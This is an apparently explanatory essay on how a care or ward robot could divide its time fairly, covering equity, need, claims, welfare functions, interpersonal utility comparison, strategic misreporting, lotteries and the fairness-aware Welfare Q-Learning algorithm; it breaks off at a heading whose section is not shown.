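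A minimum of 25% of an hour covers Ben's needs if he needs 15 minutes of help with lunch, but not if he needs 25. A minimum based on need should therefore vary from person to person. Claure and colleagues note that their algorithm allows a different minimum rate for each person.

### Contribution

An equal minimum also ignores what people have done. According to *equity theory*, people judge fairness by comparing what they put in and get out with what others put in and get out. Newcastle University's *Equity Theory* traces it to the psychologist John Stacey Adams, who introduced it in 1963 to explain when employees feel unfairly treated. A division between two people is equitable if

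outcome₁ / input₁ = outcome₂ / input₂

Outcomes include pay and status, and inputs include effort and experience. Adams was describing how people judge fairness, so having a robot apply the formula requires a further argument that those judgments are right.

The formula also leaves much undecided, including what counts as the outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben raised the money for the robot together, with Ana working 40 hours and Ben 20. If the outcome is time with the robot, she should get 40 minutes and he should get 20. If the outcome is benefit, she should get 24 minutes and he should get 36, because their utilities are then 72 and 36, the same 2:1 ratio as their hours of work.

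Inputs are also hard to define. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot assigns cookie-decorating tasks to two people and treats each person's skill as their input. Their outcome is the number of tasks they complete, weighted by how much they like each kind. The robot's objective puts a weight of 70% on efficiency and 30% on keeping the two people's ratios of outcome to input close. Seven participants rated this robot's overall fairness at 5.00 out of 7 and a purely efficient robot's at 4.86, but the sample is too small for that difference to mean much.

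Skill is an odd measure of contribution, since a skilled worker who does nothing is still skilled. Output is flawed too, because it depends on the robot's earlier choices. Suppose one worker is three times as fast as another and the robot divides the parts equally on the first day. If it then divides them in proportion to the previous day's output, the faster worker gets 75% on the second day, 90% on the third and 96% on the fourth. Hours worked would be a better measure, as long as the robot doesn't decide who gets to work.

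Rawls denied that unequal shares should reward moral merit. He thought they should cover training costs and attract people to where they are most useful. This reasoning could justify extra help for a productive factory worker, but it gives no reason to help a care home resident less because the resident contributes less.

Some computer scientists use a more modest idea of merit, requiring only that an algorithm not favor a worse candidate over a better one. A minimum share doesn't ensure this, because a robot could satisfy a 25% minimum by giving the better worker 25% of the parts and the worse one 75%. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies a strict version, in which the algorithm must give two candidates an equal chance of being chosen until it has enough evidence to tell which is better. Under this rule, the lowest achievable regret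 grows as the square of log T instead of log T.

### Need

Someone needs help if they would suffer harm without it. A person who gains little from each minute of help isn't necessarily in need, since Ben may gain slowly only because he hardly needs anything. In *Needs-Based Justice*, Miller asks whether the person with the greatest need should always come first, whether resources should go to people in proportion to their needs, and whether triage is sometimes right.

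Different ways of dividing help by need can give very different results. Suppose Ana needs 30 minutes of help to avoid harm and Ben needs 60, but the robot has only 60. Putting the greatest need first gives Ben the whole hour. Dividing the time in proportion to need gives Ana 20 minutes and Ben 40. Leaving them equally short gives her 15 and him 45. If only complete help is useful, the robot can help either Ben or both Ana and another patient who needs 30 minutes, and triage would favor helping the two. To choose among these plans, the designer has to know how much harm partial help prevents, which is again a question about utility.

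Need can also conflict with merit. Suppose one nurse looks after eight patients, while another looks after four because of a back injury. If a nurse's input is measured by the number of patients, equity theory favors sending the robot more often to the nurse with eight, but the injured nurse may need it more. Giving both nurses a minimum share protects each without settling who should get the rest of the robot's time.

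### Promises, property and instructions

Other claims depend on neither need nor contribution. If Ben has rented the robot for an hour, Ana isn't entitled to half of that hour just because she would benefit more. Policy Exchange's *On Fairness* (2011) even lists promises and private property as cases where fairness is undesirable, because keeping a promise to someone means not treating everyone equally.

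A hospital that owns a robot can tell it to serve intensive care first. Ownership gives the hospital the authority to choose the rule, but doesn't make every rule it might choose fair to the patients.

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness can cover many of these cases. A *claim*, in his sense, is a duty owed to a particular person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, point out that a claim also has an amount. Suppose the robot's operator promised Ana 20 minutes and Ben 60 but has only 40 to give. Their claims are equally strong, so each should get half of what was promised: 10 minutes for Ana and 30 for Ben. If they instead earned the 40 minutes through a joint project, on which Ana worked one day a week and Ben three, each has a claim to all 40 minutes, but Ben's is three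 times as strong. Ana again gets 10 minutes and Ben 30, this time because their claims differ in strength rather than amount.

Proportionality alone would also permit the operator to give Ana 5 minutes and Ben 15 and leave the robot idle for the rest of the time. Wintein and Heilmann therefore add that fairness requires satisfying claims as far as possible, and give this requirement priority when it conflicts with proportionality.

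Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014) argue in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths* that it is hard to put numbers on the strength of claims. The problem is worst when the claims differ in kind. We can compare one person's hours of work with another's, but it is hard to say how many hours would equal a broken hip.

### Could unequal weights do the same job?

Someone who prefers a single welfare function might try to express these claims by giving people unequal weights. A weighted sum won't work for Ana and Ben, because it never makes a compromise the single best plan. A weighted product does better:

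(3*a*)^w × *b*^(1 − w)

This is highest when Ana gets a fraction w of the hour. Setting w to ¾ gives the same plan as the 25% minimum, and setting it to ⅔ divides the time in proportion to the hours they worked. Manupriya and colleagues object that the ordinary product can't meet unequal demands. In their example, one person is due a third of their best outcome and another two thirds, but the product gives each of them half. Weights of ⅓ and ⅔ would give each person the share they are due.

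Weights can't guarantee anyone a minimum, however. Suppose a new plan would raise Ana's utility from 135 to 270 and lower Ben's from 15 to 10. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the score rises by about half, so the robot adopts the plan even if someone has promised Ben 15 units. If Ben's weight were higher, Ana's gain would have to be larger to outweigh his loss, but a large enough gain still would.

A defender of weights could reply that this is how promises should work. If Ana is choking, the robot should leave Ben and help her, which a strict minimum would forbid. The designer can add an exception for emergencies to the minimum, but must then decide what counts as an emergency.

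Weights cause a different problem when they depend on what the robot does. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva proposed judging tax reforms with weights that reflect fairness, for instance by giving more weight to a dollar if its recipient has already paid a lot of tax. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that unless such weights have an essentially utilitarian form, they produce circular rankings, in which one policy is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first.

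A robot can run into the same trouble if the weight it gives someone's gains depends on how much time it spends with them. Suppose it gives Ben's gains a weight of 4 if it spends 10 minutes with him and 1 if it spends 30, while Ana's gains always have a weight of 1. Suppose also that it has time to spare and can give Ben the same benefit at either speed. While it works slowly, a change that gives Ana 2 units of utility and takes 1 from Ben counts as an improvement, since 2 − 1 is positive. The robot then switches to working quickly, without changing anyone's utility. Now reversing the first change counts as an improvement, since 4 − 2 is positive. When the robot goes back to working slowly, it has returned to its original plan after two supposed improvements.

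We could avoid the circle by saying that the minutes matter in themselves, whatever people gain from them. Sher thinks that taking values such as fairness seriously may mean accepting some outcomes that are worse for everyone. Even a minimum share of time can produce this kind of waste. If Ana, Ben and Cem must each get a third of the hour and Cem can use only 10 minutes, the robot spends another 10 minutes with him that benefit nobody. A sensible designer would let Cem give up those minutes, which makes the minimum share a right he can waive instead of a target the robot must hit.

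## Measuring and comparing what each person gains

Every plan so far has relied on Ana gaining 3 units per minute and Ben gaining 1. A robot cannot measure these gains directly. It might infer Ana's from her requests and Ben's from a questionnaire, and the two sets of numbers may not have the same unit or zero point. How much this matters depends on the welfare function.

### Changing Ben's numbers

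Suppose a programmer multiplies Ben's scale by 4, so that he seems to gain 4 units per minute, although nothing about Ben has changed. Then suppose the programmer restores his scale but counts 30 units that he gets from elsewhere, perhaps because his daughter visits. With *b* minutes of help, his utility is now 30 + *b*. The best plans, in minutes for Ana and Ben, are:

| | Original numbers | Ben's scale times 4 | Ben has 30 units from elsewhere |
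|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 and 0 | 0 and 60 | 60 and 0 |
| Leximin | 15 and 45 | about 34 and 26 | 22.5 and 37.5 |
| Nash welfare | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 45 and 15 |

Only gains affect which plan maximizes the sum. Ben gets the whole hour because he gains 4 units per minute and Ana gains 3, while the 30 units he has under every plan cancel out. The change of scale doesn't affect the plan that maximizes Nash welfare, but the 30 units do, because 3*a* × (90 − *a*) peaks when Ana gets 45 minutes. Leximin equalizes the two totals here, so both changes affect its plan.

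One kind of change affects the result of maximizing the sum but not the result of leximin. If we replace everyone's utility with its square root, whoever was worse off is still worse off, so leximin still gives Ben 45 minutes. Maximizing the sum now gives Ana 45 minutes instead of 60.

### What each objective needs to know

Amartya Sen turned this kind of test into a general method. We decide which changes to the numbers are meaningless, then look for rules whose rankings never respond to them. The method grew out of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, about rules that know only how each person ranks the options. As Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Arrow imposed four conditions:

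- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
- The rule's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. A example with Ana and Ben shows why, if we also require the rule to treat them alike. Suppose three plans give Ana and Ben, respectively, 40 and 20 minutes, 30 and 30, and 35 and 15. Ana prefers 40 and 20 to the equal split, and Ben prefers the equal split. A rule that uses only these preferences must call it a tie. Ana also prefers 35 and 15 to the equal split, and Ben again prefers the equal split, so those two plans tie as well. Two plans that tie with the same plan should tie with each other, but both people prefer 40 and 20 to 35 and 15.

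Sen proved that knowing the sizes of each person's own gains doesn't help if we can't compare them between people, because comparing two of Ana's gains takes at least three plans and Arrow's third condition lets the rule consider only two at a time. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to let the rule use more information, including comparisons between people. The table lists what becomes possible for rules that treat people alike and meet Arrow's other conditions. It leaves out rules that favor the better-off.

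| What the numbers show | Changes that are meaningless | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Any that preserve each person's own ranking | None |
| The sizes of each person's own gains | A new zero and a new unit for each person | None |
| Whose gain is larger | A new zero for each person, one new unit for all | Sum |
| Who is better off | The same increasing function for everyone | Minimum, leximin |
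| Who is better off and whose gain is larger | One new zero and one new unit for all | Sum, minimum, leximin, rank-weighted welfare |
| Ratios between people's utilities | One new unit for all | All of the above, and the power means |
| Ratios within each person's utility | A new unit for each person | Nash welfare |

d’Aspremont and Gevers proved the result for the sum. Their sets of conditions for the sum and for leximin differ mainly in which comparisons they allow. The result for Nash welfare comes from Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*. If utilities are positive, every continuous rule that respects unanimous preferences must be a product, possibly with a different exponent for each person, and treating people alike makes the exponents equal. If utilities can also be negative, only dictatorship is left.

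*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) has a similar table but omits rank-weighted welfare. The omission is correct only if people who are indifferent between two plans can't affect the choice between them, a condition that rank-weighted welfare doesn't meet.

A rule that uses only comparisons of people's levels and gains can't penalize inequality more heavily as it gets worse. Suppose it ranks (8, 14) equal to (10, 10). Roberts points out that it must then rank (6, 18) equal to (10, 10) too, because doubling the unit and shifting the zero turns one comparison into the other. The power means between the sum and the minimum can penalize worse inequality more heavily, but they need a fixed zero and ratios between people, such as "Ana is three times as well off as Ben". Nebel (2024) calls a scale with such ratios the strongest kind on which anyone could plausibly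 measure welfare, and Roberts notes that many people would find the ratios hard to understand.

Leximin seems to need the least information, since a nurse can often tell which of two patients is worse off without knowing how much either would gain. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought this advantage was illusory once we allow any comparisons between people at all. For a robot it may be partly real, but leximin also requires knowing who would be worse off after each possible plan, which is hard to judge when two people are almost equally well off.

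The sum has a similar complication in groups of three or more. Suppose a plan benefits Ana more than it harms either Ben or Cem. The robot can't tell from this ranking whether Ana gains more than Ben and Cem lose together, so it needs to know the size of each gain and loss.

### Counting what people already have

Whether Ben's 30 units belong in the calculation is a moral question. His daughter's visits make no difference if the robot counts only what it adds, but if it counts how people fare overall, he gets 7.5 fewer minutes under leximin and 15 fewer under Nash welfare because of the visits.

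Counting everything in a person's life, not only what the robot adds, seems right for the two hospital patients, because equalizing what the robot added would have sent it mostly to the one who could walk. But the robot would have to know a great deal about residents' private lives, and families might visit less if every visit reduced the robot's help. If two services each compensated for the same disadvantage, the person would also be compensated twice. A narrower measure avoids much of this. For example, a robot that helps with meals could count only whether someone has eaten, whoever helped them.

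Nash welfare is sensitive to this choice even when people start equal. If Ana and Ben both start with 90 units, the product is (90 + 3*a*) × (150 − *a*), which is highest when Ana gets the whole hour, as it is when the robot maximizes the sum. The higher the common starting point, the more closely percentage gains track absolute gains. So a designer who measures from one of the worst imaginable states, as Kaneko and Nakamura did, may end up with a nearly utilitarian robot.

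In *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, Boehmer and Kreisel (2026) study how to divide indivisible goods among people who start with unequal utilities. They adapt EF1, which allows one person to envy another only if removing a single item from the other's share would end the envy. In their version, people compare totals that include what each started with. An allocation that meets this standard may not exist. Suppose Eva starts with 10 units and Finn with 0, and a robot has four identical items to divide, each worth 5 units to Eva and 1 to Finn. If Eva gets at least one item, Finn has at most 3 units, so he envies her even after one of her items is removed. If Finn gets all four, Eva stays at 10 and values any three of his items at 15, so she envies him even after one is removed. Both cases fail because Eva and Finn disagree about how many items make up for Finn's worse start.

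Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker standard. Finn may first set aside items to close the gap, with each item valued at what it is worth to people who started below Eva. Only the remaining items must pass the EF1 test from Eva's point of view. A simple procedure always finds an allocation that meets this standard. The people who started lowest take turns choosing items, and others join once those already choosing have caught up with them. Here Finn gets all four items, because they never bring him up to 10. He gains 4 units from items that would have given Eva 20, which is the familiar problem of a person who is hard to help. Boehmer and Kreisel also assume that the algorithm knows and can compare everyone's starting utilities, which a robot usually can't do.

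### Estimating utilities

A robot could ask people how satisfied they are. Adding up answers on a numerical scale assumes that a point is worth the same to everyone and at every level. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) found that most participants' utility curves for life satisfaction flattened toward the top, so a point mattered more near the bottom. They conclude that average satisfaction is a poor guide for policy. Leximin doesn't require points to be worth the same, but it does assume that two people who both answer 4 are equally well off. It also needs an answer from everybody. If a robot surveys 15 of 20 residents at random, it has a 25% chance of missing the one who is worst off.

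Choices are another source of evidence. A standard model, which many AI developers use to train systems on human feedback, assumes that someone chooses option A over option B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

If Ana picks A over B 73% of the time, the model infers that A is worth 1 unit more to her. If Ben picks A 95% of the time, the model infers a difference of about 2.9. It treats more consistent choices as stronger preferences, though Ben may only be more decisive. The formula also depends only on differences between rewards, so choices can't reveal where a person's zero lies. The constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward cancels out of every comparison, and the robot couldn't learn from any amount of choice data whether to start Ana and Ben at 0 or at 90.

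*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) defends a similar use of consistency. People can't perceive very small differences, and the smallest difference that each person reliably notices could serve as a common unit. This makes the comparison explicit, but it gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. A resident with dementia may notice fewer differences yet benefit no less from help.

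Observed performance, such as minutes saved or tasks finished, is measured in the same units for each person, but the robot must still assume that a saved minute benefits everyone equally.

Designers can also put everyone's utility on the same range, from 0 for no help to 1 for the full hour. Ana's utility is then *a*/60 and Ben's is *b*/60, which removes the difference between 3 and 1. The two utilities add up to 1 however the robot divides the hour, so the sum no longer favors any split, and leximin gives Ana and Ben equal time.

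*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1 across all the options. If Eva wants only one of three tasks done, that task gets a utility of 1. If Finn needs all three equally, each gets ⅓. The robot therefore counts each of Finn's tasks as a third as important as Eva's, even if he needs each one as much as she needs hers.

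A robot that knows only how people rank their options can still score those options. The Borda count, a voting method, gives each person's worst option 0 points, the next 1 point, and so on. Roberts describes it as the best guess of a utilitarian who knows nothing else. Arrow's theorem does not rule it out because it violates his third condition. If Ana prefers plan X to plan Y and Ben prefers Y to X, the two plans tie. If someone adds a plan Z that Ana ranks between them and Ben ranks last, X gets 3 points and Y gets 2, although neither person has changed their mind about X and Y. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result.

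*Optimal Voting* (2026) generalizes this approach by looking for voting rules that do well on average over possible utilities, under a chosen power mean such as the sum, Nash welfare or the minimum. That average depends on which utilities are likely. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2023) examines the claim that acceptable social evaluation requires comparing people's welfare, and concludes that it is false on a narrow reading but that we should accept a revised version. This conclusion fits these methods, which start from data about each person separately and then add an assumption that makes the data comparable.

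### When people exaggerate

If the robot relies on what people report about their gains, they have a reason to mislead it. Under the sum, Ben can get the whole hour by claiming to gain 4 units per minute, and the true total falls from 180 to 60. Under leximin, he would lose 19 minutes by making that claim. He does better by understating his gains, and claiming a quarter of a unit per minute gets him about 55 minutes instead of 45. Neither claim changes the split under Nash welfare, but he could get 40 minutes by saying that the first 20 minutes of help do nothing for him.

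Fickinger and colleagues study this problem with a robot that watches several people act, infers what they want, and maximizes the sum of their utilities. They apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which says that if the rule involves no chance and everyone has a best strategy whatever the others do, either one person decides or only two outcomes are possible. In a simulated grid, they had a program search for the demonstration that would serve one person best. An honest demonstration was best when the other person wanted something similar, but the program found a misleading one that did better when the two wanted different things.

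Misleading the robot has a drawback if the demonstration has consequences of its own. For example, someone who pretends to prefer a task has to spend time doing it. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, calculated the effect for a vote among three people over three options. When votes had no other consequences, a third of possible preferences gave a voter reason to adjust to what the others did. When people cared as much about the direct result of their own demonstration as about the group's choice, a ninth did.

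This is less reassuring for a robot that watches people briefly and then serves them for months. In the follow-up paper's grid, honesty became the best strategy only when the person cared roughly 100 times as much about the demonstration as about what the robot did afterward. Honest demonstrations can also fail to show the robot the best compromise. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it.

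In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) found that people can manipulate existing methods for training AI systems on several people's feedback, including one that maximizes the sum and one that maximizes the minimum. In the worst case, a single dishonest person can ruin almost all of the benefit under the method that maximizes the sum. But with *k* people, any method that makes honesty everyone's best strategy can produce as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total.

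Their partial remedy is to estimate how much each person cares about each feature of an outcome and use the median, which one extreme report can hardly move. The guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently. A robot with one hour to divide can't do that, because more time for Ana means less for Ben. The median also fails when three or more people each care only about their own time. Most of them then put no weight on Ben's minutes, so the median weight is 0. The method works better for things residents share, such as how loudly the robot speaks in the common room.

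### Learning the welfare function from judgments

A designer could infer a welfare function from the decisions of someone they trust instead of choosing one themselves. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the parameter p of the power means, and a weight for each person, from a decision maker's comparisons between lists of utilities. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if the weights are known, and slightly faster than the number of people if they are not. Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on data from a US nonprofit that distributes food.

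Two judgments about Ana and Ben can narrow the range of p considerably. Suppose a nurse weights both people equally and prefers equal time, with utilities of 90 and 30, to equal benefit, with 45 each. Then p must be above −1, where the two plans tie. If she also prefers equal time to giving Ana the whole hour, p must be below about 0.6. Nash welfare, at p = 0, fits both judgments, while the sum and the minimum each fit only one.

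However, the method takes the utilities as given. If we multiply Ben's scale by 4, the nurse's preference for equal time over equal benefit becomes a preference for (90, 120) over (45, 180). That preference implies an upper limit on p of about 0.65 instead of a lower limit. Learning the weights doesn't solve this. Unless p = 0, a high weight for Ben could mean that the nurse favors him or that the weight corrects for a scale that is too short, and we can't tell which from the data. A good fit also doesn't show that her decisions were fair.

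### Is it an advantage to ignore scale?

If the factor of 4 in Ben's numbers is only an artifact of the questionnaire, the robot is right to ignore it. But the factor might be real, for example if Ana wants company and Ben is in pain, and each minute does him four times as much good as before. Nash welfare still gives them 30 minutes each, and would even if each minute did him a hundred times as much good. The property that guaranteed him half the hour when he gained very little also keeps him from getting more.

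Nash welfare also compares people. It gives doubling Ana's benefit the same weight as doubling Ben's, whatever those benefits are. That may be reasonable when we know nothing about how their gains compare, but we usually know something. For example, Sen, quoted by Roberts, points out that we can be confident the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

Sen proposed using such partial knowledge by ranking one plan above another only if it has the higher sum under every plausible scale. With the original figures, Ana gets the whole hour as long as a unit for Ben is worth less than three units for her. A designer who is sure that Ana's and Ben's units differ by at most a factor of 2 can use the sum without knowing the exact rate. If the factor could be as high as 5, Sen's method leaves the plans unranked. The designer must then estimate the likely difference,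 as Roberts suggests, or use a rule that doesn't depend on it.

Nash welfare can also account for need, though not through the scale of a person's utility. If Ben needs 20 minutes of care before he is out of pain, the designer can set the zero of his utility at that point, and he gets 40 minutes. The designer could also give his utility a larger exponent. Both adjustments require someone to judge how badly off Ben is. For that judgment, it is better to rely on a nurse who can see that he is in pain than on a formula that treats his scale as arbitrary.

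## Fairness in every episode or fairness on average

Some goods can't be divided between people the way a robot can divide an hour between Ana and Ben. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, gives the standard case of one kidney and two patients who would each gain 1 unit of utility from it. Whichever patient receives the kidney has a utility of 1 and the other has 0, so the sum is 1. If a coin toss decides, each patient's expected utility is 0.5 and the expected sum is still 1.

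The economist Peter Diamond used this case to object to Harsanyi in 1967. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than picking a patient directly, but a planner who maximizes the expected sum is indifferent. The indifference comes from Harsanyi's premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, under which any gamble between two equally good options is exactly as good as either one. A ward robot faces the same choice when it has enough battery for one more delivery and two patients need it equally.

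### Why a lottery might be fair

On Broome's theory of proportional claims, the two patients have equally strong claims to the kidney. Broome holds that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly whenever they all receive the same amount, even nothing. *Treating Broome Fairly* points out the odd consequence that throwing the kidney away would be perfectly fair, though very wasteful. A lottery is the compromise, because it uses the kidney and gives the loser an equal chance of getting it as a partial substitute for the kidney itself. If one patient's claim were twice as strong as the other's, their chances should be ⅔ and ⅓.

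A utilitarian can reply that only results matter. A patient who loses the toss is just as ill as one whom the doctor passed over. If the toss prevents resentment, we can include that benefit in the utilities, and the sum will favor the toss too. This seems right about a single decision. But a robot decides many times. Although a utilitarian has no reason to object to tossing a coin each time, a programmer who thinks ties don't matter may break them by patient number, so that the same person wins every day.

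If the toss is better than either result, then even after the coin has picked Ana, tossing again looks better than giving her the kidney. Broome can answer that Ben has already had the chance his claim entitled him to, but a robot can act on that answer only if it remembers the first toss.

A lottery is also hard to justify when people could have shared. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) considers two people and two items. Tossing one coin for both items gives each person an equal chance, but it leaves one with nothing when each could have had an item. Similarly, a robot with three identical trips to make for two patients could make one for each and toss a coin to decide who gets the third trip. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) looks for similar lotteries over goods that people value differently. Ideally, nobody would envy anyone's chances beforehand, and any envy afterward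 would meet the EF1 standard, meaning it would disappear if we removed one item from the envied person's share. The paper identifies which combinations of guarantees are possible and gives efficient algorithms for achieving them.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Let G be the list of utilities that people get in one episode, such as a morning or a shift. Let W be the welfare function and E the average over everything that might happen by chance. There are two ways to score a policy:

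- Expected welfare, E[W(G)]: score each possible episode, then average the scores.
- Welfare of expected utilities, W(E[G]): average each person's utility, then score the averages.

*AETDICE* (2026) points out that the order makes no difference for a weighted sum but can matter for a nonlinear function. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with two policies. One gives two people utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The other always gives each of them slightly less than half a unit, here 0.49. The table measures Nash welfare by the geometric mean:

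| Policy | Expected sum | Expected Nash welfare | Nash welfare of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.49, 0.49) every time | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The sum is nearly the same for both policies. Expected Nash welfare is much higher for the steady policy, because the random policy leaves somebody with nothing in every episode. Nash welfare of expected utilities is slightly higher for the random policy. Replacing Nash welfare with the minimum gives the same numbers in both columns.

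Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode. But if the steady policy gave each person only a hundredth of a unit, a robot maximizing expected Nash welfare would still pick it, because the random policy scores 0. Both people would prefer the random policy, which gives each of them half a unit in expectation, so the robot's choice violates Harsanyi's ex ante Pareto premise.

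Scoring the expected utilities satisfies that premise and gives Diamond's answer about the kidney, since the toss scores ½ and picking a patient scores 0. But it ranks a gamble between two equally good options above both, which violates expected utility theory for the group. Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum can satisfy both premises, so a designer who wants Nash welfare or maximin has to decide which premise to give up.

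According to *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), expected welfare suits cases where a single run matters most, while welfare of expected utilities suits a policy that runs many times as the benefits accumulate. The first therefore fits the decision about who gets the kidney, which is made once, and the second fits the robot's choice of whom to visit first each morning, which is made hundreds of times.

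The length of an episode can change which policy has the higher expected welfare. Suppose we treat 30 mornings as one episode and score each person's total. The random policy now gives each person roughly 15 units, and its expected Nash welfare is about 14.74. The steady policy gives each person exactly 14.7 units, for a Nash welfare of 14.7. The random policy is now slightly better, though the same formula scored it 0 for a single morning. Taking turns would be better still, since each person would get exactly 15 units, but the robot would have to track whose turn it is.

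### Why fairness over time needs memory

Suppose the shopping assistant in Fan and colleagues' household serves Eva and Finn. Eva's favorite dessert gives her 4 units and Finn 1, and Finn's favorite gives her 1 and him 4. Either dessert alone gives a product of 4. If the assistant bought Eva's favorite last week, buying it again brings the totals to (8, 2), with a product of 16, while buying Finn's brings them to (5, 5), with a product of 25. If it bought Finn's last week, Eva's is the better choice now. The shop and the kitchen look the same in both cases, so an assistant that sees only the present can't tell which to buy.

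A choice that looks unfair on its own can also be the fair one once we count what each user has already received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two users have so far received 10 and 0. One action would now give them 0 and 10, and another would give them 5 each. Each action is scored with a weight of 0.8 on the lower utility and 0.2 on the higher. If we ignore the past, the second action scores higher, 5 to 2. Once we include it, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), and the first action scores higher, 10 to 7.

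Standard reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle that the best way to continue depends only on the current state. A program can therefore calculate the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows. The principle holds for a sum because past rewards add the same amount to every continuation. It fails for the product because the score of past and future together isn't the sum of their separate scores.

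The loss from having no memory can be severe. Fan and colleagues describe an environment with *n* users in which one user, chosen at random, first receives 1 unit. The robot then picks one user to leave out and gives 1 unit to everyone else. If it leaves out the user who already has a unit, everyone ends up with 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends up with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. A robot without memory picks the right user with probability 1/*n*, so its expected Nash welfare is 0.1 with ten users. A robot that remembers the first step achieves a Nash welfare of 1 every time.

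The same robot without memory gets a perfect score under the other formula, the Nash welfare of expected utilities. If it leaves out someone at random, each user's expected utility is exactly 1, so the Nash welfare is also 1. Yet with ten users, nine episodes in ten leave one person with nothing and another with 2 units.

### Welfare Q-Learning

Fan and colleagues designed an algorithm for expected welfare by adapting *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. For every state and action, the ordinary table holds one number, the total future reward that the program expects after taking that action. In Welfare Q-Learning each entry is a list, with one estimate of future reward for each user. The program also keeps a running total of what each user has received in the current episode. It repeats these steps:

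1. For each available action, add the estimated future rewards to the running totals, and compute the welfare of the result.
2. Take the action with the highest welfare, or occasionally a random one in order to explore.
3. Observe each user's reward and the new state. In the new state, find the action whose estimated future rewards have the highest welfare by themselves.
4. Move the table entry for the action just taken part of the way toward the observed rewards plus the estimates found in step 3.
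5. Add the observed rewards to the running totals.

The full algorithm discounts later rewards, and it applies the same discounting to the running totals so that past and future are comparable.

Suppose two users have total rewards of (8, 2) so far. One action would give them future rewards of (6, 1), and another would give them (1, 3). The products of the future rewards alone are 6 and 3, which favor the first action. Adding the future rewards to the current totals gives (14, 3) and (9, 5), with products of 42 and 45, so the algorithm takes the second action.

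Past benefits affect the choice in step 1 but not the estimates in step 3. The table therefore predicts what users would get if the robot ignored the past from the next step onward. Fan and colleagues treat these predictions as estimates of a lower bound on what is achievable and don't claim the resulting policy is optimal.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare, unless P = NP. In their proof, a robot meets indivisible items one at a time and gives each to one of *n* users. The best policy produces the allocation with the highest product of utilities, which earlier work had shown is hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. The problem is hard even though nothing in this environment is random. An efficient method does exist for maximizing the Nash welfare of expected utilities.

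A second theorem states that the table settles on fixed values for any welfare function, as long as the program discounts future rewards. The proof relies on the claim that each update brings any two tables closer together, which isn't true in general. Suppose one table lists (1, 4.1) and (4, 1) for two actions, and another lists (1, 4) and (4, 1.1). Matching entries differ by at most 0.1. But if welfare is the product of the two users' values, the first action is best in the first table and the second action is best in the second. The updates therefore use (1, 4.1) and (4, 1.1), which differ by 3 for each user. So the proof doesn't show that the algorithm always converges.

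Fan and colleagues tested it in two simulated worlds with episodes of 10,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs. In one, a taxi carries a single passenger at a time between several pairs of places, and each pair counts as a user. In the other, a program gathers gold, gems and swords on a five-by-five grid, and each type of resource counts as a user. They compared the algorithm with three alternatives:

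- maximizing a weighted sum, with the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare
- serving each user in turn for a fixed interval, again the best one they could find
- using the table from Welfare Q-Learning but ignoring the running totals

Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare in both worlds. In the taxi world it also had the second-highest sum. The weighted sum had the highest, but it favored the easiest trips and had the lowest Nash welfare. Serving users in turn came close to Welfare Q-Learning in the taxi world but did worse at gathering resources. Using the same table but ignoring the running totals lowered both scores in the taxi world, which is the clearest evidence that the memory helped. Fan and colleagues plot these results and discuss the rankings but don't state the size of the gains. The algorithm also learned more slowly when there were more users.

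In a further test, they raised the reward for a sword to 50 while leaving the other resources at 10. The program maximizing a weighted sum had been neglecting swords and now neglected gems instead. The program maximizing Nash welfare kept gathering much the same mixture, as expected, because multiplying one reward by a constant doesn't change which policy maximizes the product.

### Putting the past into the state

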